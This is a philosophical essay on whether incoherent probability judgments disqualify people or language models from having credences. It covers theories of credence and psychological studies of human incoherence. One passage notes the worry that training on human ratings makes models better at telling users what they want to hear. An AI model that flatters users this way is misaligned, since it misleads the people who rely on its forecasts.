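Herrmann and Levinstein describe how to pay a person by the Brier score. If she announces a credence of x, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If she announces 0.7 for the bridge, she gets 91 cents if the claim is true and 51 cents if it is false. Someone who is 0.7 confident expects to earn the most by announcing 0.7, so if she wants as much money as possible, her announcement is good evidence of her credence. A researcher can make the same offer to a language model, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the model cannot receive the payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. Without a motive to earn money, the payment scheme gives no reason to take the model's 0.7 as a credence.

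Bets raise the same difficulty. If a program bets from its user's account at 0.70 and 0.60, the user loses the 30 cents. Andrews and Sarkar compute the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a model's stated probabilities, but they use it only as a measure of incoherence and caution that the responses may not correspond to any "true" beliefs. The depragmatized reading removes the bookmaker but still concerns an agent for whom a bet can be a fair exchange. Herrmann and Levinstein suspect it is unclear whether language models have preferences. A model without preferences does not value the pair of tickets at $1.30 or any other price.

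Accuracy looks more promising, since anyone can compute a Brier score for a list of numbers without setting up bets. As probabilities for a claim and its negation, (0.7, 0.6) is further from the truth than (0.55, 0.45), whether the numbers come from a person, a model or a pair of dice. But inaccuracy is a defect only in a state that is supposed to be true. Hofweber and colleagues point out that believing falsely that one is the head chef at a French restaurant is defective, while merely imagining it is not. They argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to match the text and not the truth, although further training for truthfulness can change that. Suppose that people who discuss whether a bridge will reopen mostly write "70 percent", and people who discuss whether it will stay shut mostly write "60 percent". A model that reproduces both figures makes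 no error about the text, even though (0.55, 0.45) would be more accurate whether or not the bridge reopens.

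## Arguments over whether coherence is part of what a credence is

We need a theory of what credences are to decide whether an agent can have a credence of 0.7 that the bridge will reopen by June (p) and 0.6 that it won't (not-p), because the theorems about bets and accuracy don't settle this. Philosophers have defended four main views of what credences are.

| View | What states need in order to be credences | Verdict on 0.7 and 0.6 |
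|---|---|---|
| Strict | They are coherent | Not credences |
| Threshold | They belong to a system coherent enough to interpret | Credences, if the rest of the system is in reasonable order |
| Normativist | A norm of coherence applies to them, obeyed or not | Irrational credences, if the norm applies |
| Norm-only | Something other than coherence | Irrational credences, if they meet that other condition |

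The strict and threshold views are versions of the constitutive claim. Normativists reject that claim but think that any explanation of what a credence is must mention coherence. Defenders of the norm-only view think that we can explain what a credence is without mentioning coherence.

### The strict view

The strict view is found among theorists who define credences through a representation theorem, on which to have credences is just to have preferences that the theorem can represent. Goldstein describes this as the most radical version of interpretationism, the family of views that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour.

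Another argument for the strict view doesn't depend on preferences. Suppose someone assigns numbers to two rods, lays them end to end, and gives the joined rod a number that is not the sum of the first two. Her numbers are not lengths, because adding up in this way is part of what makes a number a length. Probability is also an additive scale, so a defender of the strict view can ask what makes an agent's confidence in p 0.7 rather than 0.5 or 0.9, if not its relation to her confidence in not-p.

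One answer is that the scale has other fixed points. An agent may be exactly as confident of p as she is of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red, and exactly as confident of not-p as she would be of drawing one if 60 were red. These comparisons place her confidence in p at 0.7 and her confidence in not-p at 0.6, which add up to 1.3. The method requires her to have sensible opinions about urns, but not coherent opinions about p and not-p.

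### Who would pass the strict test

A worse problem for the strict view is that it leaves so many agents without credences. A coherent agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, however long and obscure, which philosophers call logical omniscience. It is easy to see that the bridge will reopen or it won't, but logical truths can be hard to recognize when they combine 300 simple claims with "and", "or" and "not". Checking such a statement by brute force would mean going through 2³⁰⁰ combinations of truth values, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts work for many such statements, but the related problem of deciding whether a statement *could* be true is NP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Hofweber and colleagues cite this result to explain why testing a large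 body of text for consistency is so hard.

An agent can avoid the calculation by being dogmatic. If she is certain, one way or the other, about each of the 300 simple claims, she can work out the truth value of any compound in a single pass, give it 1 or 0 accordingly, and be coherent. If she instead keeps an open mind, giving some positive probability to every statement that could be true, then coherence requires her to give 1 to a statement exactly when it must be true, so she has to solve the hard problem every time.

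If the language includes "every" and "some", the task is impossible even for a computer with unlimited time. Suppose a program can calculate a probability for any statement and gives the basic axioms of arithmetic, taken together, a probability above 0. It can then also calculate the probability of any statement *given* those axioms. If the program is coherent, that probability is 1 for everything the axioms prove and 0 for everything they refute. Rough estimates of these probabilities would be enough to sort all statements into two groups, with every provable one in the first and every refutable one in the second. Logicians have proved that no program can do this. So the strict view excludes every human being and every computable reasoner that gives arithmetic any chance of being true.

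A defender could accept that only ideal agents have credences and say that people approximate such agents, much as real slopes approximate frictionless ones. But this doesn't help the argument that language models lack credences because they are incoherent. That argument was meant to distinguish models from people, and on this view people lack credences for the same reason.

The other response is to weaken the coherence requirement. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, noted in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. If mathematical truths count as necessary, the probability axioms permit only a credence of 0 or 1 that the digit is 7, even though 1/10 seems sensible. In the same year, Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory for limited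 agents, which replaced logical possibility with what is possible *for the person*, roughly what she doesn't know to be false. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit may then give 7 a probability of 1/10, and a calculation can change her mind just as an observation can.

Hacking's proposal excuses logical ignorance, but logical ignorance doesn't explain the incoherence in the bridge case. Anyone who understands the word "not" knows that exactly one of p and not-p is true. If she considers both questions together and still gives 0.7 and 0.6, she is incoherent even by Hacking's relaxed standard. A strict theorist who adopts that standard would still say that she has no credences about the bridge.

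### Coherent enough to interpret

Suppose a woman treats every sentence and its negation as she treats the two about the bridge. She says that it probably is raining and probably isn't, and that the shop probably is open and probably isn't. After a while, a listener would stop thinking she has strange opinions about everything and begin to suspect that she uses the word "not" to mean something other than negation.

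Donald Davidson based a theory of mind on this thought. An interpreter who begins with no knowledge of a speaker has to work out what the speaker believes and what her words mean at the same time. According to a review of Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he took from W. V. Quine the point that the interpreter must adjust each in light of the other, trying to make both as coherent as possible. If the beliefs she ascribes are wildly incoherent, she loses her grounds for ascribing those beliefs rather than others. Local lapses do not remove those grounds. Davidson's *Incoherence and Irrationality* concentrates on cases in which someone thinks, acts or feels contrary to her own conception of what is reasonable. An agent can be irrational in this sense only if she has such a conception, which suggests that she respects it much of the time.

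In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He answers that something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to the principles of our common-sense theory of persons. One of these, the Rationalization Principle, requires Karl's behaviour to maximise expected utility, given the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. Lewis adds the precondition that these beliefs and desires must be "coherent enough to permit the comparison of expected utilities".

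The bridge case shows how much incoherence this precondition allows. Suppose that a summer ferry pass would save the agent $200 if the bridge stays shut and nothing if it reopens. The expected gain from buying the pass depends on which of her numbers we use:

| Weights for reopening and staying shut | Pass costs $100 | Pass costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3, keeping her number for p | −$40 | +$50 |
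| 0.4 and 0.6, keeping her number for not-p | +$20 | +$110 |
| 0.7 and 0.6, as they stand | −$10 | +$107 |

The comparison has no settled result at $100. On all three calculations, however, buying the pass is better than leaving it at any price below $60, and worse at any price above $120. Her opinions are therefore coherent enough to explain why she buys at $10 and refuses at $150, but not what she does at $100. If Lewis's precondition is the test, incoherence removes credences gradually, and the first decisions they fail to explain are those that depend on small differences.

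Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis built only approximate rationality into the concepts of belief and desire, and that critics are wrong to read him, as they often do, as ascribing whatever attitudes would make an agent as rational as possible. Lewis saw ideal Bayesian reasoning as a standard that people would like to meet but don't, because it takes far too much memory and calculation. Common sense already expects people's approximate rationality to include errors, so an interpreter who always chose the most rational reading of a person would get that person wrong. On this account, an agent can still have credences when a pair of her probabilities adds up to 1.3 instead of 1, provided such pairs aren't everywhere.

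Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, loosened the test for individuals further, calling his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". Karl might believe himself a fool, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would leave that belief out, because he is in an inner state that normally plays the role of that belief in others of his kind. Likewise, a person with a brain injury could have credences about bridges that guide him in quite abnormal ways. This rule is harder to apply to a language model, because its kind might be human speakers, other models, or all the runs of the same model, and the choice could change the result. If it has no kind, we must interpret it by itself.

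Daniel Dennett sets the threshold by predictive success. For him, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance. In one of his examples of this strategy failing, a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter from a customer and hands back 11 cents. The boy doesn't seem to believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, and he would probably deny both. Dennett doubts that there has to be a fact about which false belief produced the mistake, although the boy clearly has many beliefs about lemonade and money.

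The main drawback of the threshold view is indeterminacy. The agent in the bridge case may well have credences, but we may be unable to say that her credence in p is 0.7 rather than 0.4, because nothing else about her favours one over the other. Lewis accepts this kind of indeterminacy. He says that when no interpretation fits every principle, there may be many ways to compromise. The threshold is also vague. None of these philosophers says how many violations, or how large a violation, it takes before an agent no longer has credences.

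It may also be a mistake to look for a numerical limit on incoherence. In *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, Henderson (1987) argues that charity in interpretation, where it applies at all, is a special case of a more basic rule, to ascribe beliefs that we can explain. By that rule, a large incoherence with a good explanation is harmless. Perhaps the question about reopening made the agent think of the new steel that had arrived, and the question about staying shut made her think of the contractor's record. A small incoherence without any explanation would be more worrying. The rule is less help with a model, since we might explain both of its answers by the statistics of its training text without ascribing any beliefs. This is close to Goldstein's complaint about such systems.

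### Coherence as one requirement among four

Herrmann and Levinstein adapt the threshold view to language models. Interpreters infer what people believe from their behaviour. A model's behaviour provides little evidence because it is almost all text, but its internal workings are entirely open to inspection. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and they set four requirements for calling it belief-like.

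Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is that the representation should be right about settled questions whose answers the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. Nobody could apply this requirement to the bridge in May. Coherence requires near-agreement with the probability axioms and the same result when someone rewords a claim. Richness requires that a method for reading the model's beliefs about p and about q also work for "p and q". Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, from cities to plants. The last requirement is use, which means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. A researcher can test this by altering the representation. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone pushes a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the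 model then recommends a newspaper to a person going out in the rain, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

All four requirements come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that people, though sometimes incoherent, are coherent enough for it to be useful to describe them as having beliefs. They don't specify how far strength on one requirement can make up for weakness on another. A representation that put 0.7 on p and 0.6 on not-p would do worse on coherence, but it might still qualify if it were accurate, uniform and constantly used. The requirements apply to a model's internal representations, and not directly to the numbers it prints.

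They also argue that coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs. A representation of what is true in some merely possible world could satisfy the axioms perfectly, and they suggest that a representation of what most Westerners believe could too. Someone who found perfectly coherent numbers inside a model would still have to show that those numbers were the model's opinions and not its record of somebody else's.

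The proposal's weak point is its dependence on human purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect better tools to make it easier to satisfy, so a representation that fails today could pass next year without any change in the model. This is consistent with their claim, which is about when it is fruitful to describe a representation as a belief, but it would be strange in an account of what it is for a model to have a belief.

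### Dividing an incoherent mind

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis suggested that an agent's inconsistent opinions may be divided into fragments, rather than forming the single faulty set assumed so far. He recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three are not. Lewis concluded that different fragments of his beliefs had guided him in different situations, that each fragment was consistent, and that the inconsistent whole had never guided him.

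The same treatment works for credences. Perhaps the agent has two bodies of opinion, each coherent. The one active when someone asks about reopening would give 0.7 to p and 0.3 to not-p, and the one active when someone asks about closure would give 0.4 to p and 0.6 to not-p. The sum of 1.3 would then come from adding the first one's 0.7 for p to the second one's 0.6 for not-p.

Andy Egan has argued that being divided like this can even be an advantage. Creatures who form some of their beliefs by quick and unreliable processes are better off if a mistake in one compartment doesn't spread to all the others. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea into a decision theory. They represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a particular kind of choice or question. In one of their examples, a person asked for an English word that ends in "mt" can't think of one,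 but when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word, she says yes at once. She has the information in both cases but can access it only when asked the second question.

Fragmentation doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience by itself, because an agent whose fragments are each fully coherent is still certain of every logical truth within each one. Elga and Rayo therefore require only local coherence, which lets an agent access further obvious logical information as her attention shifts. On their view, a rational agent is logically competent and often has reason to combine her fragments, but she needn't be logically omniscient.

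This treatment seems to suit a language model that answers two questions in separate conversations, because the model has no access to either answer when it gives the other. Goldstein discusses a related idea. If both questions come up in one conversation, the model can take its first answer into account, so a sufficiently good model that has just said 0.7 for p could go on to say 0.3 for not-p. He suggests that we might then distinguish an agent of the context, which exists for the length of one conversation, from an agent of the model. He compares this with a person who would bet incoherently if she forgot her earlier bets but bets coherently as long as she remembers them.

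Anyone can split an incoherent set of answers into coherent fragments by giving each answer its own fragment, because a single probability, such as that of the bridge reopening, is coherent by itself. The hypothesis explains something only if the fragments are few and stable and each includes probabilities for many questions. In the bridge case, it predicts that someone who asks about reopening and then about closure, with the same considerations in play, will get something near 0.7 and 0.3. If she gets 0.7 and 0.6 again, the proposed fragment is not coherent either.

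A theorist who holds that credences must be coherent can still accept that a divided agent has credences, as long as each fragment of the agent is coherent. But she cannot say that the agent as a whole has a single credence in p. A user who wants to know how likely a model thinks it is that a bridge will reopen would need to know which fragment's credence answers the question, and the fragments' credences may support different decisions about whether to buy a $100 ferry pass.

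### States to which the norm applies

Normativists connect credence with a requirement to be coherent. Nick Zangwill, who calls his view normative essentialism, holds that propositional attitudes such as beliefs and hopes have their nature partly because of the rational requirements that apply to them, including requirements on how they fit with the thinker's other attitudes. Ralph Wedgwood similarly argues in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) that nobody can fully explain what such states are without using normative terms. Applied to credences, this view implies that an agent with 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p *ought* to be coherent, and that these states would not be credences if no such requirement applied to them.

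This view is attractive because it separates credences from states that resemble them. Suppose a city official draws up two transport plans. In the optimistic plan she assumes a 0.7 probability that the bridge will reopen, and in the cautious plan a 0.6 probability that it won't. She has made no mistake, because planning assumptions don't have to agree across plans. But it would be a mistake to believe both claims to those degrees. Coherence alone can't easily explain this difference, since her assumptions within each plan may be more coherent than her beliefs. A normativist can say that the requirement to agree applies to her beliefs but not to her assumptions.

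The view that being subject to the norm of coherence makes a state a credence needs an explanation of why the norm applies to some states and not others. Saying that it applies to the official's beliefs because they are credences would be circular. Wedgwood ties possessing a concept to some disposition to use it rationally. If the norm of coherence works the same way, an agent who felt no pressure to change anything when she saw her 0.7 and 0.6 side by side might not have credences, and having credences would again require meeting a modest threshold. The norm could instead come from a function. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and a heart that has stopped is still a heart. If the function of credences is to match the truth, they can fail at it badly and remain credences.

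### Text, truth and approval

Hofweber and colleagues apply the second idea to language models. They hold that the internal states of a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, should be judged by how well they predict the text and not by whether they are true, even if they represent the world. Such a model might build an accurate picture of the world because that helps with prediction. But if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted the text better, the model would be working properly if it used that one. They conclude that these states are not beliefs and that a merely pretrained model is arational rather than irrational.

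They add that the text itself is full of contradictions, so demanding coherent states from a model whose task is to capture that text would conflict with the task. People differ because they are trying to represent the world, which contains no contradictions. This difference has to lie in aims, not in sources of information. A woman who knows about the bridge only from newspapers that contradict each other is still under pressure to be coherent, because she wants to know about the bridge, not the newspapers.

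In their view, a model's states can come to aim at truth in several ways. Developers can train the model further with rewards for truthful answers, connect it to a camera so that its states respond to its surroundings, or pretrain it on text they chose because it was true. Pretraining on text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. Once a model's states aim at truth, the accuracy argument for probabilism applies to them as it does to human credences. The model then ought to assent to not-p exactly as strongly as it dissents from p, but it can have credences without doing so.

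Hofweber and colleagues are normativists about truth and take the norm-only view of coherence. They hold that a state must be subject to a norm of truth to be a belief, and that the demand for coherence follows from that norm. This fits awkwardly with their definition of a model's credence, a formula over token probabilities that yields a number for any model, including pretrained ones. If a pretrained model has no beliefs, that number is not the strength of a belief. They do say that the formula captures strength of belief only on the assumption that we can talk about the model's beliefs at all.

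For a pretrained model, then, the normativist accepts the conclusion of the disqualification argument but rejects its reasoning. On this view, no norm of truth or coherence applies to the states behind 0.7 and 0.6, so they are neither credences nor irrational.

Herrmann and Levinstein give a reason to doubt that pretrained models are in this position. They think we can't infer how a system works from the goal of its training, because tracking the truth may be a means to that goal. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans track the truth, at least in some areas. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a state which tracks truth as a means still has prediction as its standard. But the same reasoning would make reproductive success the standard for human beliefs, so a false belief that led to more children would not be defective. A more sensible view of the human case is that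 a part can have its own function within a larger process, as the heart has the function of pumping blood although evolution selected it for its contribution to reproduction. If a pretrained model contains states that help it predict text by being accurate about the world, those states could presumably have accuracy as their function too.

A different doubt concerns the models that most people use, which developers train further on human ratings. Hofweber and colleagues treat this training as a way to give a model truth as its aim when the ratings reward truthfulness. They mention the objection that it connects the model only with what the raters *believe* to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein write more bluntly that these methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear". Philosophers of biology discuss a similar problem about frogs, which snap at any small dark moving thing.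 Nearly all such things were flies in the ponds where frogs evolved, so philosophers dispute whether the frog's inner signal has the function of indicating flies or only small dark moving things. Likewise, where raters know the answers, what is true coincides with what seems true to them.

Training for approval differs from training for truth in cases like the bridge. A rater who reads the model's forecast in March has to score it before the outcome is known in June, and so can only judge whether it sounds reasonable. One rater may approve of 0.7 for reopening, and another, who sees a different conversation, may approve of 0.6 for staying shut. Neither has any reason to object, so the training does nothing to make the two probabilities sum to 1. If the developers instead waited for the outcome and rewarded each forecast by its Brier score, the model would do better with 0.55 and 0.45 than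 with 0.7 and 0.6, whatever happened to the bridge. Training on outcomes is much more clearly aimed at truth than training for approval is.

Training for approval may be able to produce beliefs. Parents praise children for saying what the parents think is true, and the children end up with beliefs, though children can also observe the world for themselves. Hofweber and colleagues note that even perception may connect us only with how things appear, so if beliefs required direct contact with truth, people might not have them either. It seems most plausible that training for approval makes a model aim at truth in areas where raters can check the answers, and leaves its aim unclear in areas where they can't, which include most forecasts.

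Even if a model does have this aim, its incoherence is ambiguous, because it was first trained to reproduce incoherent text, which conflicts with the aim. The pair 0.7 and 0.6 might be a failure of rationality or a success at reproducing what people write. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish the two by pretraining a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose degree of incoherence they control.

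### Coherence as a standard and nothing more

The clearest defence of the norm-only view is a 2007 paper by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. They note that defenders of probabilism usually first give an account of what degrees of belief are, and then argue that those things ought to be probabilities. Eriksson and Hájek argue that each of the leading accounts fails, whether it reduces degrees of belief to betting behaviour, measures them by it, or defines them through preferences. One of their examples is a Zen monk who is more confident of some things than of others, but is indifferent among all outcomes. He has degrees of belief although he has no preferences and no interest in any bet. They conclude that "degree of belief" should be a primitive concept, one that the theory of rational belief and decision uses without defining it in other terms.

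If they are right, credence has no definition, so coherence cannot be part of one. We can then say that the agent has credences of 0.7 and 0.6 and that they are irrational. Their criticism of Lewis is less secure than the rest of their case. Elliott points out that they read Lewis as ascribing whatever attitudes make an agent most rational, which he did not do. The monk is also a weaker objection to Lewis than to a theory that determines credences from an individual's choices, since the monk might be in states that guide choices in other members of his kind.

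Logical omniscience is also a problem for the norm. If rationality requires full coherence, it requires something nobody can achieve. Defenders of the norm-only view can reply that coherence is an ideal for measuring how well an agent is doing, and that she is not to blame for falling short of it. Similarly, a golfer's score is worse the further it is above 18, although nobody has ever completed a full course in 18 strokes.

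The more serious problem is that a primitive concept gives no test for new cases. Two rolls of a ten-sided die can produce 0.7 and 0.6, and nobody thinks that the die has credences. The norm-only theorist cannot cite the numbers' incoherence as the reason, and she has no definition that the die fails to satisfy. But a concept without a definition can still have well-known connections with other things. People's credences usually respond to evidence, influence their choices and survive a change of wording, and a die's numbers do none of this. Approximate coherence could be another such connection. It would then be evidence that a system has credences, but not part of what having them consists in. A norm-only theorist and a threshold theorist could both decline to ascribe credences to a model that gives erratic answers, but they would still disagree about whether a system could have credences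 too disordered for anyone to detect.

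## How incoherent people are, and how much incoherence is too much

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how far people's judgments depart from the axioms of probability. Nearly everyone agrees that people have credences, so if people are badly incoherent, incoherent answers alone cannot show that a model has no credences. But findings differ on where human incoherence arises, and some suggest that people have coherent credences but report them inaccurately.

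### The conjunction experiments

In the most famous experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman had 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second statement, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This is the same error as giving "there will be a toll" a probability of 0.3 and "the bridge will reopen and there will be a toll" a probability of 0.4.

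Tversky and Kahneman followed this with what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people obey the rule. When 119 others rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82 percent still rated the conjunction higher. Separate ratings gave them no reason to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, as the earlier students may have done. Adding to the bank teller statement that Linda might or might not be an active feminist reduced the error rate to 57 percent. When students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56 percent chose the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error on the rating scale.

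Professional knowledge did not help physicians who ranked the possible symptoms of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, by how likely they were. Each list included an unusual symptom, such as partial paralysis, and the same symptom together with a typical one, such as shortness of breath. On average, 91 percent ranked the pair as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

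Tversky and Kahneman attribute these results to resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, and the average probability rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings of resemblance. One student accepted the conjunction rule after the experiment and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

The Linda problem is a poor guide to how incoherent people usually are, because the experimenters designed Linda's description to produce the conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts (2012) point out in *Surprisingly Rational* that most conjunctions don't produce it, and that error rates fall to between 10 and 50 percent in experiments that rule out misreadings of "and" and "probability".

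### Complements and finer descriptions

The bridge pair, 0.7 and 0.6, breaks the complement rule, but people do much better on that rule. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. If "it will reopen" has a strength of 7 and "it will stay shut" has a strength of 3, the judgments are 0.7 and 0.3. Under this formula, the judged probabilities of A over B and B over A always add up to 1.

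Support theory allows incoherence when the descriptions change. "It will stay shut because of a strike, bad weather or something else" describes the same event as "it will stay shut" but may bring more evidence to mind, say a strength of 5. The judged probability of closure then rises from 0.3 to 5/12, or about 0.42. Someone who judged reopening under the short description and closure under the long one would give 0.7 and 0.42, which add up to 1.12. *Support Theory* reports experiments in which the judged probabilities of complements add up to about 1, while those of several finer parts add up to more than the judged probability of the whole. Psychologists call this second result subadditivity.

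Both halves of the pattern have exceptions. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities people gave to an event and its complement sometimes added up to more than 1 and sometimes to less. Mentioning examples can also lower a judgment if the examples are unlikely, according to a review in *The samplr package*.

A person's probabilities for two complementary possibilities may also total 1 even if the feelings of certainty behind them do not balance. In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, Windschitl (2000) argues that asking people for a number between 0 and 100 prompts them to divide the scale between the two possibilities, which makes them weigh the evidence for both.

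### Coherent credences behind incoherent reports

Costello and Watts think that people reason by the rules of probability but read their own memories imperfectly. Suppose someone estimates how often it is windy by recalling past days, each of which carries a mark for windy or not windy. Her estimate is the share of days that she reads as windy. Each time she reads a mark, there is a small chance d that she gets it wrong, in either direction. If the true share is P, she correctly reads a fraction 1 − d of the windy days and wrongly adds a fraction d of the others. Her average estimate is therefore

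(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The underlying shares are coherent because they are counts from one set of days. The reports are not, because the errors pull every estimate towards one half. Here is what happens to a coherent set of credences about the bridge when d is 0.1, where p is the claim that the bridge will reopen by June and q the claim that there will be a toll:

| Claim | Credence | Average report |
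|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| not-p | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| q | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| p and q | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| not-p and q | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| p or q | 0.7 | 0.66 |

The complement rule still holds on average, since 0.58 and 0.42 add up to 1. So does the addition rule, Pr(p) + Pr(q) = Pr(p and q) + Pr(p or q), because both sides come to 0.92. Each side has two judgments, so the distortions cancel. They don't cancel when a person splits q into its two parts. The average judgments of the parts add up to 0.44, but the average judgment of q is 0.34, and the excess is exactly d.

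To test this, Costello and Watts analysed the judgments of 83 people about how likely the weather in Ireland is to be cloudy, frosty, "cloudy and frosty" and so on. People rated a conjunction above one of its parts in 49 percent of cases. Yet the two sides of the addition rule differed on average by only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, with 66 people, four rules that should be off by d were off by 22.5 to 26.5 points, and two that should be off by twice as much were off by 48.7 and 52.7. These deviations fit a d of about 0.25, or 25 points. People with a higher d also made more conjunction errors, as they should if noise causes the errors.

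The evidence is weaker than it looks. In the second experiment, the addition rule averaged 3.9 points below zero and a similar rule 3.8 points above it. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got almost exactly zero, but each average is more than three standard errors from zero if one treats the 594 values behind it as independent. A later version of their model adds extra noise for claims with "and" or "or", which can account for such deviations. Someone who ignored the questions and always answered 25 would also match the predictions, with 0 on the addition rule, 25 on the first group of rules and 50 on the second. But his answers for a claim and its negation would total 50, where people's average about 100, and he would answer the same for cloud as for frost.

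### Small samples and a cautious adjustment

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains the distortion as a sensible precaution. On this account, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. Someone who has imagined a single throw at a coconut, which hit, would be rash to conclude that she always hits. So she behaves as if she had also seen β successes and β failures. If the claim is true in S of her N cases, she reports (S + β) / (N + 2β). With β = 1, a single hit leads to an estimate of two thirds rather than 1.

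Suppose a woman has the coherent credences in the table, imagines eight futures whenever someone asks her a question, and has a β of 1. Her report is then (S + 1)/10. When someone asks her whether the bridge will reopen, it reopens in six of the eight futures, so she says 0.7. When someone later asks whether it will stay shut, she imagines eight new futures, and it stays shut in five, so she says 0.6. Her answers are the bridge pair, although her credences are 0.6 and 0.4.

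This result would not be unusual. Her two reports add up to 1.3 or more about one time in ten, to 0.7 or less equally often, and to exactly 1 only about one time in five. She rates "p and q" above q about 22 percent of the time. Her average reports match those in the table, because the averages here are the same as in the noise model with d = β/(N + 2β) = 0.1.

The two accounts differ mainly over conditional probabilities, such as how likely frost is on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about two pairs of closely related weather words and checked four rules for each pair. The noise model predicts an average of zero on all eight checks, while the Bayesian Sampler predicts deviations in a particular direction for each pair. Seven of the eight averages deviated as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. In an experiment with 84 people and less closely related weather, these rules could not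 distinguish the two accounts. When the researchers fitted both models to individual answers instead of averages, the noise model did as well as the Bayesian Sampler or better, provided people could draw large samples.

What matters more for the question about credences is that, in both models, reports can stay incoherent on average even when the underlying state is coherent. So it is a mistake to assume, as people often do, that noise averages out and that any incoherence left after many repetitions must belong to the state. The woman's reports on q and its two parts would still be incoherent after a million repetitions, though nothing is wrong with her credences. Whether the models can explain persistent incoherence this way depends on which rule is broken. In both, reports on p and not-p average a total of 1, so neither model could explain why someone's reports on them kept averaging a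 total of 1.3.

Even under the Bayesian Sampler, people are not wholly coherent internally. Zhu and colleagues note that using the same β for every kind of claim implies inconsistent starting assumptions. Someone who starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely for "p and q" and for "not-p and q" cannot consistently do the same for q. A different adjustment, barely harder to calculate, would keep their reports coherent on average, but it doesn't fit what people do. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people prefer a single simple adjustment because it is often unclear whether a claim is simple or compound.

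### The parity argument

According to the parity argument, people have credences even though their probability judgments often and predictably break the axioms, so breaking the axioms does not by itself prevent a state from being a credence, in a person or a model. If the argument succeeds, it refutes the strict constitutive claim that only coherent states can be credences. It gives no positive reason to think that a model has credences.

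The argument infers that people's states are incoherent from their incoherent judgments, and the noise accounts challenge that inference. If people's credences are coherent and only their reports are not, a defender of the strict claim can say that people meet its requirement, though she would have to explain how they could be certain of every logical truth, as coherence requires. But she then can't treat a model's incoherent answers as proof of an incoherent state, because people would often be giving incoherent answers from coherent states. The disqualification argument needs both the strict claim and the link from outputs to states. Human incoherence undermines the strict claim if it lies in people's states, and the link if it lies in their reports. She could still defend the link for models on separate grounds, for instance by finding errors that noise could not plausibly produce.

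Some philosophers and psychologists reply that people have no numerical credences, only a rough sense that some things are more likely than others. On this view, people invent the numbers when an experimenter asks for them. About 55 percent of the answers in the weather studies were rounded to a multiple of five, which may be some evidence of this. The bridge pair might even come from a reasonable but imprecise opinion. If someone's confidence in reopening ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, her confidence in closure ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and she will say 0.7 and 0.6 if she reports the top of each range.

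But the students in the Linda experiments didn't have to give numbers, only say which statement was more probable. Tversky and Kahneman observe that the conjunction rule also holds in theories that replace single probabilities with upper and lower ones. So people's comparisons seem to be incoherent too, unless the students were judging resemblance instead of probability. The reply also gives little support to the disqualification argument, which was meant to show that models lack something people have. If people have only imprecise confidence, we should ask whether models have that too.

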